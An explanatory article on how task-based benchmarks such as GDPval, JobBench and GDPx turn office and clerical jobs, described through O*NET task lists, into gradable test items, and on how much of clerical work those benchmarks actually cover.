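# AI benchmarks for office and clerical work: what task-based tests of labour measure

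## What is a task-based labour benchmark?

A task-based labour benchmark is a fixed set of work tasks, tied to real occupations or paid projects, on which researchers score AI systems. A typical task is ordinary office work, such as filling in a spreadsheet, reconciling two sets of records or drafting a report. The system receives instructions and files much as an employee would, and graders judge its finished work by a workplace standard. People read the scores as evidence about which jobs AI can do, so it matters how the designers turned a job into a test.

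The data entry keyer makes a convenient first case. Keyers transfer information from documents such as bills and sales reports into a computer system, and the job sounds like typing. O*NET's *Data Entry Keyers*, the entry for the job in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, breaks it into nine tasks, each with an importance rating out of 100. Here are seven of them in short form:

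| Task | Importance | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find and correct data entry errors, or report them | 96 | Core |
| Compile, sort and verify data before entry | 93 | Core |
| Compare data with the source documents | 89 | Core |
| Read source documents and enter the data | 88 | Supplemental |
| Store completed documents | 85 | Core |
| Keep logs of completed work | 80 | Supplemental |
| Resolve garbled messages with cryptographic procedures | 60 | Supplemental |

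Entering data is only a supplemental task for a data entry keyer in O*NET. *Task Statements* classifies a task as core only if its relevance is at least 67 percent (roughly, the share of respondents who say the task belongs to their job) and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. Document entry has an importance rating of 88 out of 100, well above the threshold, so it must have fallen short on relevance, which means about a third or more of the keyers who answered don't do it. Three of the five core tasks involve checking. A test that only measured how fast and accurately a system copies fields from a form would miss most of what the database classifies as critical to the job.

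### O*NET and the job as a bundle of tasks

Most work on AI and jobs in the United States starts from O*NET, because it describes nearly every occupation in the same format. The August 2026 release holds 18,838 task statements, each linked to exactly one occupation. *Task Ratings* covers 911 occupations, with job holders and occupational experts rating tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. The frequency scale, set out in *Task Categories*, has seven steps, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". According to *What's New?* (2026), the August release updated the ratings for 205 occupations, which leaves about 700 with older ones. Some task statements are also dated, such as loading machines with cards and tape, which is still listed for data entry keyers.

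Task statements belong to single occupations, so the database also describes work using "work activities" that many occupations share. For the keyer, "Working with Computers" rates 93 and "Processing Information" 88, but communicating with supervisors and colleagues is close behind at 82. These broad activities are divided into about two thousand detailed ones, which make jobs easier to compare but can hide important differences. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of casino cage workers and online merchants. Both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cage worker cashes a patron's check in person and the merchant emails a confirmation. Software could plausibly do the merchant's task but not the cage worker's.

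O*NET also records working conditions, which task statements leave out. Among keyers, 88 percent call accuracy extremely important, 56 percent face strict deadlines every day, and 78 percent have face-to-face discussions every day.

The lists reflect a view of work that labour economists have developed since the early 2000s, in which a job is a bundle of tasks. On this view, a new technology takes over some tasks, leaves others unchanged and sometimes creates new ones. The approach is attractive because it breaks a question that researchers cannot test directly, such as whether AI can replace keyers, into nine smaller questions that they can test.

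The answers for each task don't simply add up to an answer about the whole job, though, because that also depends on how the tasks affect one another. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points to work by the economists Gans and Goldfarb on "O-ring" jobs, in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. In such jobs, effects on employment might appear only once AI has reached every task to some degree. Anthropic also cites the economists Autor and Thompson, who look at how much expertise the remaining tasks demand. If a machine did the copying and left a keyer to deal with the discrepancies, the job might shrink or become more skilled, and we can't tell which from the task list alone.

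Eloundou and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about their own method, because they are unsure that an occupation can be fully broken down into tasks. The list may omit skills that competent workers use without naming them, and some tasks can only be done after others. They concede that if the breakdown misrepresents how people actually work, most of their analysis would not hold. A benchmark that samples tasks from the same lists has the same problem.

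### From a task to a test item

A one-sentence task statement, such as "read source documents and enter the data", can't be graded on its own, so a test writer has to turn it into something a system can attempt. The input files might be forty scanned invoices, a list of supplier codes and a blank spreadsheet. The instructions tell the system to enter one invoice per row, look up the supplier code, and flag any invoice whose lines don't add up to its printed total. The finished spreadsheet is the deliverable, meaning the file or record that the task asks for. The writer can grade it by comparing each cell with a correct version or by using a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry different weights. For example, a rubric might give a certain number of points for correct supplier codes and a different number for flagging the incorrect totals.

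A benchmark item does not test work that its writer has already done. Somebody has already gathered and sorted those forty invoices, for example, although sorting and verifying data before entry is the second most important task on the keyer's list. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a curated set of sources removes the choice of which evidence to use, and a prescribed format removes the choice of how to present the result. They want designers to report the kind of work each item represents, the setting, the product that the next person or system needs, and the part of that product that the grade checks.

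The last two can differ a lot. Hua and colleagues give an example from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, in which the task is essentially record-keeping. The system gets a file of users, some credentials and a simulated cloud service, and has to write a script that uploads the users' records to storage. Six automatic tests then check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original file. Hua and colleagues altered the script in three ways, and all three versions passed. One extra check caught all three. A pass on the original item therefore supports the claim that a script ran and wrote something, but not that the records are correct.

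Benchmark items are linked to occupations in O*NET in two ways. Some designers begin with an occupation and commission tasks for it, as OpenAI did for its benchmark GDPval. Others begin with a website or an office application, and the items are linked to an occupation later, if at all. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make these links for 43 existing benchmarks. The model read the items' instructions and picked matching paths through the database, for example from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. In a sample of 90 items, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90 percent of the time. That is good enough to sort items by subject, but it doesn't establish that an item is as hard as the real task or matters much to the people who do the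 job.

The system under test is usually an agent, which is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a command line. Wang and colleagues require it to work in an interactive environment and to alternate between observing and acting. With the invoices, an agent opens a scan, fills a row, sees that the supplier code doesn't exist, and goes back to the list. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a budget. A score always depends on both the model and the harness, because a model that reads invoices perfectly will still fail if its harness can't save a spreadsheet.

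### Could it, does it, do people let it?

Benchmark scores circulate alongside two other kinds of number about AI and work, and the three are easy to mix up.

Exposure estimates ask whether AI *could* help with a task. The best-known set comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 had human annotators and OpenAI's model GPT-4 read O*NET's descriptions and judge whether a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half. The quality had to stay the same, in the sense that whoever received the work wouldn't notice or care about the model's part in it. A task got the label E1 if a chatbot alone would do that, E2 if it would take additional software, and E0 otherwise. Their main measure of an occupation's exposure, β, counts an E2 task as half an E1 task:

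β = (share of tasks labelled E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks labelled E2)

They estimated that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. The figures are dated, since the annotators had the models of early 2023 in mind. They are also judgements, because no model attempted any of the tasks. The annotators knew language models better than they knew the occupations, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In the occupation averages, a core task counts twice as much as a supplemental one. Applied to the keyer's current list of five core and four supplemental tasks, that rule gives data entry one fourteenth of the total weight, half as much as storing completed documents.

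A benchmark tests whether a system actually does the task when given the files. It also applies a different standard from exposure, which requires only that the system save time for a person who stays involved. A benchmark generally requires a finished deliverable. A task can therefore count as fully exposed even if every system fails the corresponding test item, because a flawed draft may still halve the work of someone who knows how to fix it.

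Usage data show whether people hand the task over to AI. In March 2026, Anthropic matched traffic to its Claude models with O*NET's tasks. It counted a task as covered if language models could in theory speed it up and enough work-related use appeared in the data. It gave full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assisted a person, then averaged the results by the time each task takes up in the job. Data entry keyers were 67 percent covered, among the ten highest occupations. Anthropic calls reading documents and entering data the keyer's "primary task", while O*NET calls it "supplemental". Both could be true if the task takes up the whole day for the keyers who do it and the others never do it.

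AI use can lag well behind what is feasible. Authorizing drug refills counts as fully exposed in the 2023 labels, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Some of these gaps may be due to the model's limits, and others to legal constraints, special software or the need for a human check. Heavy use doesn't prove that the work is good either, because the traffic data show only what people asked one company's products to do, not whether they could use the results.

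### The work-sample test

Employers had to judge competence from short tests long before AI systems existed. One such test is the work sample, in which an applicant performs part of the job. A typing test is the simplest example. *Work Samples and Simulations*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes applicants for an administrative post who transcribe an internal memo or file paperwork at a workstation as close as possible to the real one. Assessors watch them or count the errors in the memo. Work samples are expensive to build and can become outdated. The guide gives the example of a typewriting exercise in an office that has moved to word processors. Even so, they have a long record in clerical hiring. When OPM (2001) dropped the compulsory written test for certain federal clerical jobs, work samples were among the methods it offered agencies instead.

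Content validity, one of the main things personnel psychologists ask of a test like this, is how well the items represent the work. According to the Uniform Guidelines' *Questions & Answers*, which US agencies wrote to explain their 1978 rules on hiring tests, content validity is stronger when a test measures a larger proportion of the important job behaviours and resembles the work more closely. By that standard a plain typing test is weak for keyers, because it resembles one supplemental task and leaves out the checking. Adding a batch of records with planted errors to check against the originals would improve it considerably.

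Criterion validity is how well the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as performance on the job. An employer could test two hundred new keyers, wait six months, and see whether the high scorers make fewer errors or process more records per hour. The Uniform Guidelines accept error rate and production rate as measures where they matter to the job. They also ask for a substantial number of people, a considerable range of performance and a reliable measure of job performance, and they warn that a test that predicts well in one workplace may not in another. They further caution that evidence that a pass mark screens out people who would probably fail at the job doesn't justify ranking the people who pass, and this applies directly to AI leaderboards.

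The guidelines lost their standing in federal hiring in July 2026, when OPM (2026) removed references to them from its regulations. This followed a Justice Department opinion that the guidelines unlawfully encourage race-conscious decisions. The two ideas of validity come from psychology and don't depend on this dispute over discrimination law.

OPM rates work samples highly on both content and criterion validity for human applicants, but the reasoning may not carry over to machines. Anyone with an AI benchmark's items and the O*NET list can begin to check its content validity by comparing the two. Checking criterion validity takes more work, because someone has to score several systems, have each one work on real records, and see whether those with higher scores make fewer mistakes on the records.

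## How is a job description turned into a test?

O*NET lists far more tasks than anyone could turn into test items, so a benchmark's designers have to decide which occupations to include, who writes the tasks, and which tasks to keep. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is a good example because its designers published most of these decisions and the numbers behind them. OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025 and presented the paper *GDPval* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The benchmark is named after gross domestic product (GDP), which its designers used as the starting point for selection.

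### From GDP to 44 occupations

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8 percent) to information (5.4 percent). They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. From each sector they took the five occupations with the largest wage bills (the total pay of everyone in the occupation), provided that the work was "predominantly digital". Retail trade has only four, so the list has 44 occupations.

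Assigning each occupation to a single sector has some odd results. General and operations managers, who work in every kind of business, count as retail, and so do private detectives. Customer service representatives count as finance, and supervisors of office staff as health care.

An occupation could also qualify with a much smaller wage bill in some sectors than in others. Concierges ranked fifth in real estate with a wage bill of $1.8 billion, while project management specialists ranked fifth in professional services with $108.8 billion. A digital occupation in professional services could therefore have a wage bill almost sixty times that of concierges and still be left out. Real estate contributes more to GDP than professional services does, but workers in its five occupations earn about $62 billion a year in total, compared with $741 billion for the five in professional services.

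GDPval uses GDP and wages to choose occupations, but does not weight its scores by either. Each occupation gets 30 tasks, so concierges count for as much as general and operations managers, whose wage bill is 265 times larger. The designers say that their budget could not cover every industry and occupation, and that they started with the largest.

### How digital is a job?

To find out which occupations were predominantly digital, the researchers gave each O*NET task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to answer 1 if the task was "primarily digital/knowledge work" and 0 if it was "primarily manual/physical". They then weighted the answers using O*NET's ratings for importance (out of 5), relevance (out of 100) and frequency (out of 7):

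task score = (importance/5 + relevance/100 + frequency/7) ÷ 3

weight = task score ÷ sum of all task scores in the occupation

digital score = sum of the weights of the tasks labelled digital

An occupation needed a digital score of at least 60 percent to be included. Patwardhan and colleagues treated core and supplemental tasks alike, whereas Eloundou and colleagues counted core tasks double. O*NET had no ratings for some occupations, including software developers, so Patwardhan and colleagues counted tasks for those instead.

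The paper works through one case in full, the counter and rental clerk, who might work at a car rental desk or a dry cleaner's. These are the clerk's 16 tasks, in shortened form:

| Task | Weight | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute charges and receive payments | 6.97% | Digital |
| Receive orders for services | 6.67% | Digital |
| Greet customers and discuss what they want to rent | 6.65% | Manual |
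| Answer telephones | 6.62% | Digital |
| Provide information about rental items | 6.56% | Digital |
| Explain rental fees and policies | 6.53% | Digital |
| Advise customers on use and care of merchandise | 6.52% | Digital |
| Rent items, arrange services, accept returns | 6.39% | Manual |
| Inspect and adjust rental items | 6.38% | Manual |
| Receive, examine and tag articles | 6.27% | Manual |
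| Prepare rental forms | 6.23% | Digital |
| Keep records of transactions and customer numbers | 6.20% | Digital |
| Reserve items and keep records of rentals | 5.89% | Digital |
| Recommend products and services | 5.67% | Digital |
| Prepare merchandise for display, purchase or rental | 5.65% | Manual |
| Allocate sports equipment | 4.81% | Manual |

The ten digital tasks add up to 63.86 percent, so the benchmark includes the clerks. But relabelling any one of these tasks as manual would exclude them. Even if it were the task with the lowest weight, recommending products (5.67 percent), the score would fall to 58.19 percent, which is below the cutoff. The benchmark would then lose real estate's second-largest occupation by wages.

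Some of the labels are debatable. GPT-4o labelled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual, but advising customers on the merchandise as digital, although both are conversations that often happen across a counter. Labelling the greeting digital would have raised the score to 70.5 percent, while labelling the advice and the recommendations manual would have lowered it to 51.7 percent. The weights make little difference by comparison, because averaging three ratings leaves every task close to one sixteenth of the total. Without weights, ten digital tasks out of sixteen give a score of 62.5 percent.

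Few of the other occupations are this close to the 60 percent threshold. Recreation workers are even closer, at 62.5 percent, but the next lowest, concierges, score 71 percent, and 27 of the 44 occupations score 90 percent or more. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), calls the threshold "a starting point". A different threshold would leave most of the list unchanged.

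A bigger problem is that, according to the announcement, the "digital" label tests whether a task involves physical work or manual labour, not whether someone could do it on a computer. By this measure, registered nurses are 81 percent digital and pharmacists 90.5 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues checked their scores against a measure of task content by the economists Acemoglu and Autor, and found that occupations with more digital tasks involve more non-routine cognitive work and less manual work. This is good evidence that the score separates cognitive from manual work, but it doesn't show how much of a nurse's thinking happens at a screen rather than at a bedside. GDPval includes only work that people can do on a computer, so its nursing tasks involve documents such as care plans.

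### From an expert's own work to a task

After choosing the occupations, OpenAI recruited people who had worked in them. Recruits needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and about one applicant in ten got through. OpenAI also looked for a record of promotion and management responsibility. That filter seems sensible for lawyers but might suit order clerks less well, because a clerk with that record may no longer do an ordinary clerk's work.

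The experts based the tasks on their own professional work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that the expert produced. An order clerk, for instance, might take a batch of purchase orders she once handled, replace the customers' names with invented ones, and ask for a spreadsheet of the items on back order. OpenAI allowed the deliverable to be either an actual piece of work or something modelled on one.

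GDPval uses O*NET to pick the occupations, but the tasks come from what the experts remembered and chose to write up. The researchers mapped the tasks back to O*NET only afterwards, to make sure they covered a broad range of each job. The importance and frequency ratings that helped a job qualify have no stated role in choosing its tasks. A duty that takes up every morning could therefore have one test item, or none, if the experts found other duties more interesting to write about.

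Every task then went through review, in roughly this order:

1. An OpenAI model screened the draft. It checked that the task belonged to the occupation and involved mainly computer work, and it flagged missing files and tasks that looked too simple. The writer could ignore its advice.
2. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements.
3. Someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with the context provided.
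4. A third reviewer sent comments back to the writer until the task met the standard.

Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The process must have caught many unclear or unrealistic tasks, but it also affected which kinds of tasks remained. The paper's example of a task that is too simple is one that looks like five minutes of work. Much clerical work consists of tasks about that long, such as correcting an address or finding a missing invoice number, and a clerk's skill lies partly in doing hundreds of them without a mistake. The third step also favours tasks whose instructions and files include everything needed to do them.

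Experts in the occupations rated how representative the finished tasks were, giving an average of 4.43 out of 5. This is encouraging, but most of the reviewers came from the same pool as the writers. They also rated each task separately, whereas content validity, described in section 1 as how well a test's items represent the work, depends on the whole set. Thirty tasks could each be typical of a job and still leave out half of it. The public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that the researchers counted.

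### What is a task worth?

GDPval puts a dollar value on each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The expert who wrote the task supplied the hours, and reviewers from the same occupation checked them. OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five from each occupation.

| | All 1,320 tasks | 220 public tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
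| Mean hours | 8.63 | 9.49 |
| Median hours | 4 | 5 |
| Range of hours | 0.25 to 605 | 0.5 to 100 |
| Mean value | $391.44 | $398.46 |
| Median value | $147.31 | $174.81 |
| Range of values | $8.53 to $32,028.70 | $12.59 to $4,114.20 |

The medians describe a typical task better than the means, because a few very long tasks raise the means. At least three quarters of the full set take less time than its mean. The longest task takes 605 hours, or fifteen weeks of full-time work, and alone adds almost half an hour to the mean. The paper also reports its averages inconsistently. Its main text gives an average of 7 hours per task, while its cost analysis gives 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, for the public tasks, which are listed elsewhere at 9.49 hours.

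The dollar figure is an estimate of the wages a typical member of the occupation would earn for producing the deliverable once. It excludes benefits and overheads, and no client agreed to pay it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that it probably understates what their own experts would charge, because they recruited unusually experienced people but valued their time at the median wage.

A task's dollar value also doesn't measure what the work is worth to the employer. Ten minutes spent noticing that a supplier has billed twice costs a few dollars in wages and might save thousands. Nor does the value reflect how often the work comes up. An $8.53 task done every working day costs the employer over $2,000 a year, but the benchmark still values it at $8.53. For both reasons, adding up the values of the tasks a model passes would not show how much labour it could replace. The total wouldn't show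 the saving either, because someone still has to check the work. OpenAI's headline result is based on the number of deliverables, not their dollar values.

### Work that employees want to hand over

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to starting from economic value. They argue that benchmarks built this way tell "a replacement story", because they always measure how much paid work an AI system can produce without the person. They think a benchmark should also consider which duties workers want to be rid of, since workers know the job best and would have to share it with an AI.

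The preferences come from a survey in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which covered O*NET tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly. Workers were asked to suppose that an AI system could handle a whole task from their occupation, and to rate how much they would want it to, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Entirely"). They rated only tasks they knew, and first had to consider how much they enjoyed the task and whether automation might threaten their job. The final database covers 1,500 workers, 844 tasks and 104 occupations, and 46.1 percent of the tasks averaged above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

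Surveys like this can reveal demand that doesn't show up in usage data. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot around the start of 2025, so a test designer choosing tasks from chat logs would hardly have noticed those workers. But the survey collected only 7,016 ratings, even before the researchers removed occupations with fewer than ten participants, so tasks can average no more than about eight ratings each. One or two people could therefore move a task across the midpoint.

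Li and colleagues kept occupations whose average was above 3, but then ranked them by wage bill, so the choice of the final 35 still depended partly on economic value. Within each occupation, they kept duties that also averaged above 3 and that they could turn into gradable digital tasks. Experts recruited through the online platforms Prolific and Upwork sketched tasks from these duties, and the team expanded the sketches with AI assistance. The result is 130 tasks, half in a main set and half in an easier one.

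JobBench differs most clearly from GDPval in its treatment of reporters. Checking reference materials for facts was the duty reporters most wanted to hand over. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues describe, the system produces an edited article from sources somebody has already assembled. In the JobBench task, it has to work through five years of water-quality readings, a state report on lead in children's blood and an interview, look up further federal data, and flag the claims that the evidence doesn't support.

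JobBench also has four tasks for data entry keyers, the occupation from section 1. One is based on the keyer's core duty of comparing data with source documents, which workers rated 3.5. The AI system gets a quarter's sales orders in three versions: an export from the customer database, the records that keyers entered in the company's accounting and operations software, and scans of ten handwritten order forms. Where the versions disagree, the handwritten form is treated as correct, or the customer database if there is no form. Of the 30 orders, 17 contain discrepancies. In one, somebody typed 1,020 units instead of 1,200. In another, the unit price is $5.05 instead of $5.50, which the AI system can confirm because 800 units at $5.50 come to the recorded total of $4,400. The AI system has to deliver an error log, a corrected master file, an audit report and a compliance checklist.

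This is much closer to the keyer's job as O*NET describes it than a typing test would be. The grading has gaps, however. JobBench groups its pass-or-fail criteria into rubrics, and each rubric earns its points only if every criterion in it passes:

task score = points for rubrics passed in full ÷ total points

For the 1,020 units, the system must log the error, give the right figure, classify the mistake as a transposition and name the source that introduced it. If it does everything else but calls the mistake a typo, it gets nothing for that rubric. The twelve rubrics cover the error log, the report and the checklist, but not the corrected master file, which is presumably what the company would use afterwards. They also don't cover whether the system flagged the two orders from unregistered customers, although the instructions require it. Hua and colleagues found the same kind of gap in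 the record-uploading task, where the tests never compared the rows.

In the last stage of quality control, Li and colleagues ran several AI agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents between them had passed more than 90 percent of its rubrics at least once. This is a good way to find rubrics that are broken or impossible to satisfy, but it also removes tasks that were beyond the agents of the time. The scores therefore leave out some of the work that workers might most want help with. GDPval's reviewers instead asked whether another professional could do the task.

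In the May 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scored highest, with 45.9 percent on the main set and 47.8 percent on that set's ten office and administrative tasks. GPT-5.5 came second with 42.7 percent in OpenAI's Codex. Newer models have since overtaken both. Scores also depended on the harness, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 36.9 percent in Claude Code and 30.6 percent in OpenClaw. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier set, which needs no web search and has fewer conflicts between files. An AI model graded the tasks, and its scores were within 0.7 points of those from a stronger model that the researchers used as a check.

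Li and colleagues say that progress on their leaderboard corresponds to gains in workers' satisfaction and productivity, but they measured neither. Workers were surveyed about an AI doing the task completely, and in JobBench each agent works with nobody to consult. JobBench therefore still tests automation, though of tasks that workers would be glad to lose. When Shao and colleagues asked separately how much collaboration a task would need, the most common answer in 45.2 percent of occupations was the middle level, an equal partnership between person and AI, which JobBench doesn't test. A keyer who no longer has to compare records may get better work or lose the job, depending on the employer.

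### Domains where the money might go

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, rejects both O\*NET and GDP as a starting point. Its benchmark, *GDPx*, came out in November 2026. Version 1.0 has 206 tasks in 11 domains, written with 14 specialist data companies. The domains include chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading, law, finance and software engineering. None is clerical, and the designers deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

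Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the most capable models very profitably. On that view, a benchmark that spreads its tasks across the economy puts most of them where the best models will make little difference. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argued that many tasks are already not worth the price of a top model such as Claude Fable 5.2. They criticise two broad benchmarks, GDPval and Agents' Last Exam.

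This argument is reasonable if the purpose is to compare the most capable models, a condition Kan and colleagues state themselves, because a task that every good model can do doesn't help anyone choose between them. It is a poor argument if the purpose is to learn about office work. It makes no sense to pay for the most expensive model to reconcile sales orders, but a cheaper model might be able to do it, and that is what matters for the keyer. Revenue also doesn't show where jobs change most, because AI companies could earn most of their money from chip designers and traders while the largest changes in jobs happened among clerks, whose employers pay very little for the software.

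The choice of domains also rests on a forecast that AI will be most useful in these eleven, which GDPx scores can't test because the benchmark doesn't measure the other domains. The designers also wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail. Tasks this hard are unlikely to be representative of an ordinary week at a law firm, for example, although the designers describe them as representative of their domains.

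### Projects that someone has already bought

Designers can also start from projects that a client has paid for. OpenAI did this before GDPval with SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance software projects and the sums paid for them. The Remote Labor Index applies a similar idea to remote freelance projects more generally. Because a buyer wanted the work and agreed to a price, nobody has to guess whether it was worth doing or estimate its price from hours and a median wage.

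Only some work is sold as separate projects. A client can buy a logo, a piece of software or a one-off clean-up of a customer list, with a brief at the start and a file at the end. Companies rarely buy an accounts clerk's work that way, because most of it arrives in small pieces throughout the day and depends on what happened the day before. Salaried employees do that work, so no invoice shows what each piece cost. A benchmark built from purchased projects will have better price data than GDPval but will probably contain less routine office work.

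## Which office jobs do the tests cover?

Six of GDPval's 44 occupations are clerical or close to it. With 30 items each, they make up 180 of the benchmark's 1,320 items, or about one in seven. O*NET places five of them in its office and administrative family and counts counter and rental clerks as sales workers. Patwardhan and colleagues give these wage bills:

| Occupation | Sector in GDPval | Wage bill |
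| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service representatives | Finance and insurance | $123.70 billion |
| Supervisors of office and administrative staff | Health care | $107.02 billion |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | Manufacturing | $38.50 billion |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | Health care | $37.87 billion |
| Counter and rental clerks | Real estate | $17.42 billion |
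| Order clerks | Wholesale trade | $3.86 billion |

Together these occupations earn about 11 percent of the roughly $3 trillion paid to all 44, so clerical work makes up a slightly larger share of GDPval than of total pay. But 70 percent of the clerical pay goes to customer service representatives and office supervisors, who spend much of their time dealing with people. The list does not include data entry keyers, bookkeeping clerks, payroll clerks or general secretaries.

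Choosing occupations by wage bill works against small and low-paid ones, especially in sectors with a high cutoff. A clerical occupation with 100,000 workers earning $40,000 each would have a wage bill of $4 billion, enough to replace order clerks in fifth place in wholesale trade. To qualify in professional services at the same pay, it would need 2.7 million workers, while an occupation that paid $160,000 would need 680,000.

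The benchmark may still test some of the work done in occupations it leaves out. Medical secretaries also enter data, and order clerks check orders against records. Job titles don't show how much of this work the benchmark includes, so it helps to look at the tasks.

### 63 percent or 14 percent

Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval's 220 public items involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities (63 percent), but only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the benchmark's 44 occupations (14 percent).

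Both figures can be true because the 41 activities are shared across the whole economy, while the 1,470 tasks belong to particular occupations, about 33 to each. The activities are broad headings such as "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". One item from any occupation is enough to cover a heading, and most items cover several. An accountant's item that involves looking up figures covers "Getting Information" for the whole benchmark, but it covers only one or a few of the accountant's tasks and none of the order clerk's. With five public items per occupation, the 208 tasks covered average fewer than five per occupation. The full set has six times as many items and presumably covers more.

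The 14 percent figure bears more directly on content validity, because the activity figure could be just as high if a whole occupation were missing. GDPval could cover "Working with Computers" and "Processing Information", two of the keyer's main activities, without including any tasks from a keyer's job.

The 1,470 tasks include some physical ones, which GDPval leaves out on purpose. Excluding them would raise coverage from 14 percent to only about 16 percent, because the 44 occupations have an average digital score of 89 percent. A more serious weakness is that the figure counts every task equally, when five tasks might take up most of an order clerk's day or almost none of it.

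### Where benchmark designers put their effort

Most of the effort on other benchmarks, which could fill the gaps GDPval leaves, has gone into programming. Wang and colleagues matched 43 benchmarks to O*NET and compared them with US employment and pay in March 2026. Many of the benchmarks' 72,342 items were very similar, so the researchers used a sample of 10,288. They kept sampling each large benchmark until new batches added little coverage. Computer and mathematical work had by far the most items, although it accounts for 7.6 percent of employment. Management had 1.4 percent of the matches and legal work 0.3 percent, even though 88 percent of management work and 70 percent of legal work is digital.

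The imbalance also appears in the activities tested. The items concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and very few involve dealing with other people. This gap matters for clerical jobs too, even data entry keying.

A benchmark with more items doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of jobs. WorkArena, a benchmark of tasks in web-based office software, has 16,833 items, but Wang and colleagues found that it covers only 6 of 23 job families. GDPval's 220 public items cover 11, which ties it for the most of any benchmark in the study. The researchers also found 24 of the 41 work activities in GDPval, close to OpenAI's own count of 26. These counts are generous, because a single item is enough to cover a job family, however small a part of the job it tests.

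Wang and colleagues think designers have favoured work that is easy to describe in instructions and easy to check automatically. This explanation fits programming well, since a test can run the code. It explains the neglect of clerical work less well, because a program can also check whether a list of orders has been reconciled correctly. Office work may in fact be better covered than most fields, since it is one of three areas, along with computing and business, where the researchers found a fair number of tasks with more than about six steps.

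### Mercor's map

The most detailed count of office occupations comes from Mercor, a company that pays experts to help train and test AI models. It published Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* in October 2026. The map covers 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks from O*NET, and Mercor built it in three steps:

1. It chose 29 benchmarks. They had to give agents realistic work to carry out, have at least 25 public tasks, and still be difficult for the best models. Mercor exempted its own benchmarks from the requirement for public tasks, because it has access to their private ones.
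2. An AI model read each benchmark prompt and tagged it with every O*NET task that seemed to correspond to it, a method adapted from Wang and colleagues.
3. Mercor counted a task as covered if it had tags from at least five prompts, and an occupation as covered if it had at least one such task.

By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks (5 percent) and 208 occupations (23 percent). The number of occupations is unrelated to the 208 tasks in GDPval. The benchmarks cover 21 of 51 occupations in the office and administrative family, compared with 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics and 33 of 48 in business and finance. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations.

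The figure of 21 out of 51 overstates coverage of office work, because an occupation counts as covered if even one of its tasks is. A clerical job could be on the map because of one spreadsheet task, with the rest untested. Across the whole map, covered occupations have an average of 4.4 covered tasks, while O*NET lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation.

Mercor also found that, among tasks with similar exposure to AI, benchmarks were more likely to cover those in occupations with larger wage bills. They cover lawyers' exposed tasks heavily but barely cover the similarly exposed tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks. OpenAI built this pattern into GDPval by choosing occupations based on wages, and it also appears across this wider set of benchmarks. The benchmarks provide the least evidence about what AI can do in smaller, middle-income office occupations.

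Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. That figure includes jobs such as construction and cleaning, which no test of computer work would cover, so it isn't an estimate for office work. The covered tasks make up 5 percent of the task list but 10 percent of working hours, as one would expect if benchmark designers favoured large occupations.

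Mercor acknowledges several biases, most of which make coverage look lower:

- The 29 benchmarks are only some of those that exist, and every omission can lower the count. Mercor calls the results provisional for this reason.
- It limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers coverage in heavily tested fields such as software engineering.
- It left out benchmarks that the best models have largely solved, so tasks that are easy for AI may look untested.

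The last of these matters most for clerical work. If models had mastered a test of copying fields from a form, Mercor would have dropped the test, and the task could appear on the map as a gap. An uncovered clerical task might be one that nobody has tested or one that AI systems already do well, and the map doesn't show which.

The tags may also be unreliable. A model with no limit on how many tasks it can assign may assign too many, which would make coverage look higher. Mercor compared the tags with those of human experts, but only on its own *APEX Benchmarks*, which test fields such as law, accounting and software engineering. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the model tags clerical prompts.

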